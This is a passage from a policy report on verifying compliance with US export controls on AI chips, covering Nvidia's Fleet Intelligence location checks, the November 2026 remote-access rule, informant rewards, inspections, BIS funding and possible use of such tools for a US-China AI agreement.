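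It is less clear which part of the pressure mattered most. The press had reported the condition for South-East Asian partners by 6 November. That was before reports the following week made the Megaspeed inquiry widely known, six days before Jensen Huang resigned, and 13 days before the remote-access rule took effect. So the scandal over Huang cannot have started the policy, though it may have helped to widen it just before the congressional hearings. Longer-running causes include the government's investigation of Megaspeed and the effort to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill.

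Nvidia may also have hoped that its own system would make Congress less likely to impose a stricter one, or that Commerce would accept Fleet Intelligence under the Act. In either case, the pressure would have created demand for location checks, but not necessarily for the most secure ones.

There is also a little evidence of demand from customers. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval for chips. If BIS gave faster approvals to monitored data centres, many other companies would probably adopt it too. But this evidence is one executive's conditional promise about a free product, so it does not show that anyone would pay for verification.

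### Weak points in the system

Nvidia has yet to show how well its location estimate withstands deception. An independent laboratory could test this by putting servers at known sites, sending their traffic through other countries and altering the agent, then publishing how often the service named the wrong country. It should test Hopper and Blackwell chips separately, because attestation would support only the Blackwell results. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outsiders can inspect what leaves the server, but they cannot tell from the code alone how accurately Nvidia's cloud service turns that data into a location.

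Resold chips are a larger gap. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, but the smuggling cases also involve straw purchasers, resellers and shell companies. A chip that goes to one of these intermediaries and is never enrolled will not appear on the dashboard. A neocloud could also enrol its chips, pass an audit, and later sell some. The agent's manual lists retiring a machine as an ordinary reason to unenrol it, so a removal alone would not be suspicious. Nvidia could ask for proof of what happened to the machine or watch for its serial number under a new owner, but a buyer in China would be unlikely to enrol it.

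Customers can also stop reporting without selling anything. Someone with administrator access can unenrol the agent, switch it off, or have it save data to a local file instead of sending it to Nvidia. The dashboard shows when a machine was last in contact, and version 1.8 added a chart of the share of machines online over the previous ten days. Nvidia could therefore notice if a fleet stopped reporting, but its announcement of the requirement did not specify a deadline for enrolment, a limit on how long a machine could stay offline, or a penalty for exceeding such a limit.

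The obvious penalty is to refuse further sales. That would seriously threaten a neocloud that plans to expand, because it needs a steady supply of new chips. It would matter much less to a shell company that had placed its last order, so Nvidia would have to enforce the requirement before a suspect customer had all the chips it wanted.

Nvidia would also be checking its own sales. It designs the chips, earns money when they sell, runs the attestation service, estimates the locations and signs the reports. Even in the arrangement that Intel describes, Nvidia's service checks the Nvidia chip. Nvidia could lose a good customer over a false alarm, while a missed diversion might go unnoticed for years. It has reasons to be honest, including legal liability if it knows about a diversion and the attention it now receives from Congress. But it could not meet the standard that BIS set in January 2026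 for testing laboratories, which may not have a financial interest in the sale.

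## Licences, inspections and whistleblower rewards

The government can enforce export controls without relying on Nvidia or new chip technology. It can refuse a sale, make the seller investigate the buyer, send an inspector, or pay people to report smuggling. If these methods work well enough, Congress and the Commerce Department will have less reason to require location checks, although some of the methods would work better with chip verification.

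### The November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The remote-access rule narrows that exception by requiring a licence for chips that will provide Chinese companies with computing power above its threshold.

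This duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers on that scale, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster adds that the threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among connected sites. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

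Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 2,000 chips for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. If each chip is just below the January rule's processing performance ceiling of 21,000, the rented chips add up to almost 21 million, well above the 12 million threshold for needing a licence. All 2,000 chips would still pass a location check.

The rule's licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil targets diversion, which location checks are better suited to detect. However, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes location verification. According to the summary, the rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The rule therefore creates direct demand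 for customer checks, although Nvidia chose to add location software.

The rule also puts pressure on foreign governments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws, and that it was reviewing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). A government in that position could use location records to show that chips had stayed in the country, although Singapore did not propose this in its reply.

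In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), Dille called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing but probably does not explain its substance, since Wiley describes the rule as "long-awaited". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, said that China had been exploiting such gaps for years.

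The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule itself, which is unusual. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Anyone predicting whether the government will require location checks therefore also needs to consider the views of officials outside the Commerce Department.

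### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026. When they announced the vote on 22 May, the bill still had to pass the House and be signed by the president (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

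Under the bill, an informant would be paid in four steps:

1. The informant sends original information to BIS through a secure online platform.
2. If BIS finds the report credible, it must open a formal investigation within 60 days. It updates the informant every 30 days.
3. If the information leads to a fine, the informant can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected.
4. The rewards and the programme's running costs come from a fund that the fines finance, and anything left over goes to the Treasury.

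If BIS collected a $50 million fine, the reward would be between $5 million and $15 million, which could persuade a well-paid manager to risk reporting an employer. But if the offender were a shell company with no assets, BIS might collect nothing, and the informant would then get no reward. Smugglers often use such companies, so the rewards should work best against established businesses that can pay a fine. The bill provides for confidentiality and protection from retaliation, but that protection may be hard to enforce for a warehouse worker in another country.

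The sponsors modelled the programme on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards for reporting financial wrongdoing. It suits smuggling because moving thousands of servers takes many people. In the Super Micro case, anyone at the logistics firm could have reported the alleged scheme while the servers were still in transit, when a delay-based check cannot work. An informant could also reveal that a data centre was secretly renting chips to a Chinese company.

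Rewards and location checks would work well together. Informants will not come forward in every case, and they may not know how many chips are missing. If someone reported that a data centre had sold a quarter of its chips, officials could have every chip at the site transmit its identity and location. The results might help BIS decide which reports to pursue. This would matter more if the 60-day rule left its small staff with many investigations to open.

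The bill could still reduce political demand for location technology, because a senator who wanted to act against smuggling without a dispute with the chip industry could support only the rewards. The bill appropriates no new money and requires no changes to chips. It passed the Senate unanimously, while the Senate version of the Chip Security Act never received a recorded vote of its own.

### Ten methods compared

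Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to verify compliance with export controls, choosing only methods that they think could be ready in about a year. They rate each one for maturity, effectiveness and the access it requires:

| Method | What it checks | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documentation checks | Location | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
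| On-site inspections | Location | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Location | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Location | Novel | High | Not invasive |
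| Enhanced customer checks | User | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | User | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business cross-checks | Use | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Compute provisioning audits | Use | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

An "established" method is already used for export controls or in another field, while a "relatively established" one would need some adaptation. A method with "high" effectiveness is hard to evade even for a well-funded organisation linked to a state. A sophisticated opponent could get around a "medium" method, and someone with moderate resources could defeat a "low" one. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not come from tests.

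The three methods rated high all check location. The four that check users or uses are rated medium or lower, so the November rule depends most on the kinds of checks that Avellar and Grunewald think are easier to evade.

Two of the ratings for the delay method look generous. Avellar and Grunewald define "not invasive" as relying on information that is public or that the company already reports. A chip's reply to a landmark server is neither public nor already reported, and the owner has to let the messages through its firewall. "Relatively invasive", which covers limited remote access to a company's systems, seems a better fit. The high rating for effectiveness is also hard to reconcile with the weaknesses they describe, such as an attacker taking control of a landmark server. They also say that very fast private links could make a chip seem to be somewhere else. That could mislead a system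 that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the inspectors its licence, a list of chip serial numbers, a map of the server racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. The inspectors confirm the identities of those staff and check a random sample of chips against the list. Avellar and Grunewald say serial numbers should serve only as an initial screen, with attestation from a running chip as stronger confirmation.

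A small sample can detect a large diversion. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors try to find *n* randomly chosen chips, the chance that at least one will be missing is approximately:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre should have 5,000 chips, but its owner has sold 500, or 10 per cent. If inspectors ask to see 30 chips, they have a 96 per cent chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If the owner has sold only 50 chips, the chance falls to 26 per cent. These figures assume that the inspectors can tell a real chip from a replica and that the owner doesn't know which chips they will choose.

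Sampling makes inspections practical, but someone still has to travel to each site. The result also goes out of date, because an owner who passes an inspection in January could sell chips in February. Delay-based checks can run every day, which is their main advantage over visits.

Inspecting by video costs less than sending inspectors to the site. In a remote video inspection, fixed cameras film the equipment, and each camera has a cryptographic certificate that proves which device recorded the footage. Each camera should also be in view of another, so that any tampering is recorded. This method has precedents in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses sealed cameras to monitor nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a video walkthrough, which needs no permanent cameras, an employee carries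 a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions.

AI-generated video threatens both methods. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to hold up a new code or open a particular rack, but a genuine video can still show a fake server, and a remote auditor cannot touch the equipment. Attestation would also help, because the auditor could choose a server at random and have its chip sign a fresh number during the call.

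Avellar and Grunewald also cite Iraq as a warning. The IAEA at first relied heavily on inspecting facilities one by one, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the late 1980s. It later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. Chip enforcement faces a similar danger, because even a perfect inspection of a declared data centre would not detect an undeclared one.

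Random return requests would bring chips to the inspectors. BIS would choose serial numbers from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would look for replicas and swapped serial numbers, then send the real chips back. If a chip did not arrive, BIS would investigate. To save money, the programme could start in a few higher-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

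The short deadline makes it harder to bring a chip back from another country, but a smuggler might still be able to fly a single chip from Shenzhen to Singapore within 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore have the owner use an established courier, which should leave a record of where the parcel was sent from.

Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add little to data centres' existing work of replacing failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 5,000 chips would replace about 23 a year. A request for 30 chips, as in the sampling example, would more than double the year's replacements. BIS could ask each site for fewer chips, but it would then be less likely to catch a small diversion there. The burden still seems tolerable, especially if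 BIS lends replacements from a reserve stock, as they suggest.

Return requests are the closest substitute for delay-based checks. They need no firmware, landmark servers or connection to the data centre's network, and they also work for chips in storage. However, BIS would need the central register, along with secure storage and trained staff at its foreign posts. It does not have the register yet, and the Chip Security Act would not require one.

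### Checking customers and what they rent

Exporters already collect basic information about their customers, such as addresses, incorporation dates and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald would require more in high-risk cases, such as when an order doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs. The exporter would identify the buyer's real owners and use specialised software to compare company records with government blacklists. These steps could stop a sale before any chips ship, which no location check can do. But a smuggler may hide behind owners with no known links to China, and an honest buyer might resell its chips later.

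An independent audit could then confirm that the exporter had done these checks and had not deliberately avoided learning about a buyer. Exporters might fail to report customers whose orders were large enough to trigger an audit, so BIS would compare their reports with its own licence and shipment records.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest comparing a customer's declared use of chips with its line of business. Unusually heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for example, might justify questions. This comparison works poorly against skilled opponents, who can set up a company whose supposed business needs a lot of computing power.

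Compute provisioning audits would show how much computing a cloud company had supplied to each customer. For each customer, the cloud company would calculate:

total computation = peak speed per chip × share of that speed used × seconds of use × number of chips

Avellar and Grunewald treated these audits as preparation for possible future rules, since American export law did not directly regulate cloud access at the time. The November rule makes the audits much more relevant, but its threshold applies to the capacity available to Chinese customers, not the total computation they do. Suppose one customer uses 500 chips for 30 days and another uses 1,000 for 15 days. If the chips are identical and equally busy, both customers do the same amount of computation. But if the chips are just below the January rule's performance ceiling, the first customer has about 10.5 million units of capacity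 and the second has about 21 million, so only the second exceeds the threshold.

An auditor checking compliance with the rule would therefore need records of how many chips each customer had at any one time and evidence of who each customer was. A Chinese developer could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud.

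Customer checks do little to reduce the need for location tools, because verifying who a buyer is doesn't show where the chips are. However, strict customer audits could leave companies and officials with less time and money for location checks.

### Accredited private auditors

BIS cannot do all these checks with its current staff, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the administration's requested budget increase would fully solve the problem. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, an idea that Aarne and Grunewald developed in a separate IAPS report in March 2026. No such system exists yet.

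Under the proposal, BIS would keep a list of approved auditors and specify what their reports must contain. A company would submit its shipping records and inventory through an online platform, and an auditor would inspect the site in person or by video. The auditor would report the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. BIS officials would focus on high-risk cases and keep the power to investigate and punish. Auditors could also review customer checks and choose the chips for return requests.

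Keeping auditors independent would be the hardest part. If companies could choose their own auditors, a lenient auditor might win more business than a strict one. The January 2026 rule offers a partial model. It requires testing laboratories to be free of conflicts of interest and, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, allows them to choose their own samples of chips. As a further safeguard, BIS could assign auditors to sites itself.

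Accredited auditors could be among the first regular users of chip-level tools. A firm responsible for dozens of data centres would save money if attestation and timing checks showed which sites needed a visit. But adoption depends on the standard BIS sets. If auditors could meet it by photographing serial-number stickers, firms would compete on price and few would invest in anything better. If BIS required attestation from a random sample of running chips, every auditor would need a way to collect it, and customers with older chips might need new software.

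Auditors could also address Nvidia's conflict of interest. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers set up the landmark servers and that exporters or chip owners start the checks when BIS asks. An accredited auditor could run some of the servers instead, so that the company selling the chips would not be the only one measuring their location.

### Which methods reduce demand for chip-level tools

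Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods in layers. Delay-based checks would run continuously, video would help resolve anomalies, and inspectors would visit the riskiest sites. Inspections would support the chip-level tools, because someone has to find out why a chip has stopped responding.

Inspectors could replace the timing network if BIS had enough of them. Suppose BIS were concerned about 20 data centres in South-East Asia and could visit each one every month without warning. Daily timing checks would reveal a missing chip sooner, but that might not justify building a new system. The inspectors would still need a reliable way to identify replicas, so a larger inspectorate would reduce demand for landmark servers much more than demand for attestation.

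A flat ban would also reduce demand for verification. If BIS refused every licence for chips going to the five countries named in the November rule, companies there with headquarters outside the United States would receive no new chips for BIS to track. American companies there could still receive chips without a licence, and the Chip Security Act might let them vouch for their own inventories. But a ban would make smuggled chips more valuable, which could shift smuggling to countries where buyers do not need a licence. Location checks would still be useful in those countries, and for chips already in the five named in the rule.

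Export enforcement can create demand for chip verification most directly through licence conditions. The January rule, published in the Federal Register, already requires buyers to screen their users to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could similarly require a buyer in Malaysia to have every chip report its location within 60 days of delivery and daily after that, with an inspection if too many chips failed to report. BIS could do this without waiting for Congress. Buyers that wanted more chips would have a strong reason to comply.

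The resulting market would at first include only companies that need licences, and BIS could drop the condition as easily as it added it. Even so, a chip designer would have to develop the firmware for the first such licence. BIS is accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so companies that would welcome location checks in return for faster licences can propose this.

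## Who would pay for the tools

If export licences required location checks, exporters or their customers would have to pay for them. The government could also pay from its export-enforcement budget, which the Trump administration wants to nearly double. So far, the administration has requested the extra money mainly to hire people.

### BIS's budget

Money reaches a federal agency in stages. The president requests an amount. Congress may authorise a programme, which permits spending on it but does not provide the money. Congress must separately appropriate money for each fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. The agency then has to spend it.

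For most of the past decade, BIS's growth had little to do with AI chips. Its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). About 60 per cent of the added funding came in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS used it mainly for controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and for a new office that guards the supply chain for communications technology.

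The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $191 million in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, it asked for $303 million and 830 positions (BIS, *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, 2025). The House Appropriations Committee's bill offered the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but the Senate committee approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress enacted $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026).

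For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $450 million, an increase that the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* calls the largest in the bureau's history. This time both committees came close to the request:

| Fiscal year | Requested | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
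| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414.2 million | No full-year amount by 30 November 2026 |

The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, which cuts the Commerce Department's overall funding by 8.8 per cent but raises BIS's funding by 91.5 per cent. The Senate figure comes from a Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft dated 12 November. Support for a larger BIS is therefore strong in both chambers, but BIS does not have the money yet. In September Congress passed a stopgap law to fund the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such a law generally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels.

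Another stopgap is likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds as expecting one to last until February or March, and the administration has reportedly suggested 31 March. If BIS stayed at its current funding rate until then, it would receive about $118 million for the first half of the fiscal year and have only six months left to spend any increase on hiring.

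Even appropriated money can go unspent. In March 2025 a congressional committee asked the White House budget office to explain why it was blocking $20 million that Congress had given BIS, about 12 per cent of the bureau's budget by the committee's count. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) noted that the office had not replied by 21 April.

### What the extra money is for

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), he asked for the enforcement unit to grow from $122 million to $301 million, from 299 positions to 669, and from 25 overseas officials to 65. He also asked for $11.7 million for engineers and technical experts, and $20 million for a programme whose import investigations lead to tariffs. These items make up about $211 million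 of the requested $215 million increase. His prepared testimony did not mention location verification.

The requested enforcement money leaves no obvious room for chip verification technology. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), 290 new agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each, which presumably covers more than their pay. The request also includes 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. At the same cost per post, they would use up the rest of the enforcement unit's requested $179 million increase. BIS is plainly not asking Congress for money to buy chip technology, though it could still fund verification from the money budgeted for each post or from its existing budget.

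BIS wants 38 engineers to make technical assessments, advise on licences and testify in criminal cases. They could also judge whether a company's location system works, a skill the bureau would need if the Chip Security Act passed.

The Senate draft's paragraph on BIS lists rewards for informers among the permitted uses of the money but earmarks nothing for verification. The committee was willing to earmark money for a particular kind of enforcement elsewhere in the bill, which reserves at least $16.4 million of another agency's money for enforcing special duties on Chinese goods. The lack of an earmark for verification is not conclusive, because committees often give agencies more detailed instructions in the reports that accompany their bills. The draft would also set no deadline for BIS to spend $94 million, which would suit a technology project lasting several years.

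In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) listed "advanced analytics" right after more personnel among its priorities for new resources. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June would have the bureau replace its main computer systems, analyse trade data from outside suppliers and use software that maps supply chains. A related bill would continue this work through fiscal 2030 if Congress appropriated the money, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 4920*. Software companies that sell trade data are better placed to benefit than companies that verify chips, although a modern database would make location checks more useful by letting officials look up where a chip should be.

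Concern about smuggling has clearly helped BIS ask for more funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited chip smuggling and the bureau's outdated technology when it urged Congress to grant the full increase. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves in fines. Recent figures make that plausible. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, and its $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment, was larger than its appropriation for fiscal 2026. However, fines do not automatically add to BIS's budget, and many chip smugglers use shell companies that could never pay fines this large.

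Large fines may do more to create private demand. A company that has seen a competitor pay $252 million has good reason to spend on compliance. But a seller's liability depends largely on what it knew about a buyer, so the company may well spend the money on screening customers before the sale. Location checks on AI chips would probably not have helped in Kessler's other examples of large penalties, which involve chip-design software, micro-electronics and automotive software.

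### The tracking companies' letter

In June 2026 six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* names GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis as three of the six. The companies called the bill's requirements "technically feasible" and argued that stronger checks would bring American chip companies faster export approvals, larger deals and new markets.

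NBC News describes the signatories as specialists in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology, but GeoComply is best known for making sure that online services reach customers only in approved places. Its clients include Amazon Prime Video, the betting company FanDuel and the BBC. Multibeam makes electron-beam equipment for chip factories, and Fortaegis works on hardware security.

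The difference between tracking a shipment and verifying a working chip matters for the market because an independent supplier could sell shipment tracking today. It needs only the cooperation of the companies handling the goods. A supplier can attach a device to a crate or follow the carrier's records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking carriers' tracking data, air waybills and warehouse logs against the export licence. Shipment tracking covers the journey, when the chip is switched off and timed signals are useless. But a tracker on a crate can't show whether the chips are still inside. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, after which an investigator would have learned little from the original packaging.

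To verify a working chip, the supplier needs a reply that no other machine could have sent, and it depends on the chip's designer for this. GeoComply's experience with people who lie about their location would help it spot suspicious network routes. But a betting company can refuse service to a phone whose owner will not share its location. An AI chip in a data centre has no such reading to share, and the seller has already been paid.

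NBC News points out that the signatories would gain if the Act led Commerce to require technical checks. But suppliers' hopes are weak evidence that customers will buy. The companies' lobbying for a mandate suggests that they do not expect exporters to buy much without one. The mandate they endorsed might not bring them much business either, because the House committee had already added audits and signed company statements as ways to comply.

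GeoComply's chief executive, Kip Levin, made a commercial case for location checks, saying they would let legitimate buyers prove their compliance and make policymakers confident enough to approve larger exports. A neocloud might pay for the checks itself, but only if BIS offered faster approval in return.

### Start-ups

A few start-ups work on the chips themselves. Lucid Computing sells location verification for AI chips. ZeroRISC, founded in 2023, works on verifying what a chip is and whether anyone has altered its software. It raised $10 million in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *ZeroRISC raises $10M to expand open-source silicon security platform* (2025). Its main product is a security chip based on OpenTitan, an open-source design that ZeroRISC's founder, Dominic Rizzo, started. The chip checks that a device starts up with the right code, and it blocks unauthorised programs.

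ZeroRISC's investors were backing security across the chip supply chain, a purpose that does not depend on export controls. Their investment is therefore evidence of the same commercial demand that led Nvidia to develop attestation. It can still help export enforcement, because better protection for a chip's identity makes a location check harder to fake. A chip company or neocloud paying for location checks to obtain a licence, or BIS paying for a trial, would be stronger evidence of demand created by enforcement.

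### Money or the chip designer's cooperation

The estimated cost of a timing system is low enough that funding is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the top estimate of $12.5 million a year, a landmark network would take less than 3 per cent of BIS's requested budget, about the cost of 26 of the new agents and support specialists. Spread over the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence already covers, the network would cost $125 per chip a year. CNAS described an order of H100s priced at about $50,000 per chip, including servers, so the annual cost would be about 0.25 per cent of the purchase price.

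BIS could not simply buy the system, however. Anyone can rent the landmark servers, which are ordinary machines, but the chips also need firmware that signs each challenge quickly and predictably. Only the chip's designer can readily supply that firmware, because a modern AI chip accepts only firmware that its designer has signed. Avellar and Grunewald therefore assign both the firmware update and the landmark network to manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD. The firmware is the cheaper of the two, at under $1 million.

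Outsiders have some ways around the problem, but the response times of existing attestation may vary too much, Tee and Happel's fingerprints take too long, and the radios that Rajaraman and colleagues propose would require new hardware. A firmware update from Nvidia would be simpler and probably more accurate.

Until recently Nvidia had little reason to provide a tracking system for its chips. It earns the same from a chip sold to Malaysia whether the chip stays there or is later smuggled out. Tracking could also bring legal risk, because a company without a tracking system can more easily say it did not know about a diversion. And customers might suspect that any system able to locate a chip could also disable it.

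Nvidia changed its position in 2026 without any public money, when smuggling began to threaten its access to export markets and its standing in Congress. The prospect of losing a licence or facing a stricter law could evidently influence a company too large to be much influenced by a subsidy of a few million dollars.

This argument applies to building a basic system. Public money could matter more for work that a chip designer would rather not do, such as paying independent experts to try to fool the location checks, or having someone other than the seller run the landmark servers. BIS would also need staff to follow up failed checks. If 2 per cent of 100,000 chips failed to report in a month, officials would have 2,000 cases to review, most of them probably faults or maintenance. The planned increase in agents would help, though BIS did not request them for that purpose.

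### Whether a free tool leaves a market

Independent suppliers would struggle to sell neoclouds a tool that Nvidia gives away and requires. Nvidia also has the chips' reference measurements and sales records, and it can withhold the next shipment. An independent supplier can match none of these advantages. GeoComply and the others supported the Chip Security Act, but if Commerce accepted Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as compliance with it, Nvidia could take most of the market.

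Fleet Intelligence would leave some gaps. It covers only Nvidia's products, while export controls also apply to AMD's fastest chips. A cloud company that uses both might pay for one system that works across them. Another gap is shipments in transit, which companies already in the tracking business are well suited to cover. Nvidia's service also lacks attestation for the H100 and H200, although an outside company would struggle to offer good checks on those chips without Nvidia's help.

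Independent suppliers' best prospect is probably a rule barring sellers from verifying their own sales. BIS has already applied that principle to the laboratories that test H200s bound for China. If it applied it to location checks, accredited auditors would need their own tools and could pass the cost on to the companies they inspected. BIS would also have to require chip designers to give those auditors access to the signing firmware on fair terms, because otherwise Nvidia could decide which auditors were able to offer a product.

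## Whether tools built for export enforcement could serve an international agreement

An auditor who relies on Nvidia's firmware might satisfy the Commerce Department but is much less likely to satisfy China. This matters because Avellar and Grunewald hope that export enforcement can test methods for a later agreement on AI. They add that smuggling would make such an agreement harder to verify, because nobody can easily trace or recover a diverted chip.

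The paper is a guide to enforcing export rules and does not test its ten methods against the terms of any particular agreement. If the United States and China agreed, for example, not to train any AI model above a set amount of computation until it had passed certain safety tests, each government would want proof that the other was complying.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out what that proof would involve. Their study, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Companies would declare their large groups of chips, called clusters, and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

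1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. The declared work followed the rules. In the example, the model passed its tests.
3. The declared clusters did no other large jobs on the side.
4. Nobody had a large cluster that they had not declared.

Location checks help only with the last of these. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from the factory to their destruction, so that nobody could secretly gather large numbers of them. They think hard-to-forge chip identities could help, and export enforcement would supply something close to these identities for some chips.

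The other three tasks limit how much this helps. A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster and a 10 per cent chance of noticing a secret job in a declared one. If better location checks raised the first figure to 80 per cent, the government would still run the secret job in the declared cluster, and its risk of detection would stay at 10 per cent.

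Location checks are fast enough to help enforce an international agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, includes a simple model suggesting that two rivals would keep to an agreement if inspectors could catch a cheating side early enough to hold its chance of winning the AI race to 75 per cent or less. Each side would also have to expect at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe without an agreement, and value winning less than 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. Training a leading model takes months, so a daily check is easily fast enough to show that chips have disappeared, though it would not show that chips still in place had started a forbidden job.

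### Exported chips and all the others

China would worry most about American chips that never leave the United States. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act excludes these chips, and Nvidia requires only neoclouds abroad to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia could put the same firmware on chips for American customers, but export enforcement gives nobody a reason to do so.

Chips made in China are a harder problem, because American law cannot make Huawei install anything. But Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced some form of confidential computing, which normally includes attestation, so Chinese chips may be able to prove their identity in a similar way. Even then, American inspectors would have as little reason to trust Huawei's keys as Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's.

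An agreement would also have to track chips from an earlier stage. Aarne and Petrie's registry would include the machines inside chip factories, and inspectors would visit randomly chosen production lines to look for unregistered AI chips. Older chips would need a census based on manufacturers' sales records. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find most of these chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own the great majority and already keep records for export controls. They doubt it could prove that no government had a secret data centre.

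Smuggled chips would leave the largest gap in that census. By Epoch AI's median estimate, they made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each chip that enforcement keeps off the grey market is one fewer for inspectors to find later, so enforcement would help an agreement even if the agreement used none of its tools. The Chinese government would have to admit to having the smuggled chips already in the country. The United States might need to promise not to punish the buyers, and export officials have no reason to offer that today.

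An agreement would also require detecting shorter moves than export enforcement does, because the concern would be a chip moving from a declared data centre to a secret one in the same country. Timing over the ordinary internet is too imprecise to detect such a move, so inspectors would need a landmark in or beside each declared site, or they would have to visit.

### One trusted verifier or two suspicious ones

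In export enforcement, an American company installs the keys and runs the checks, and the result only has to convince American officials. Under the example agreement, each government would have to let the other side examine its chips, and would have to believe the evidence it got from the other side's chips.

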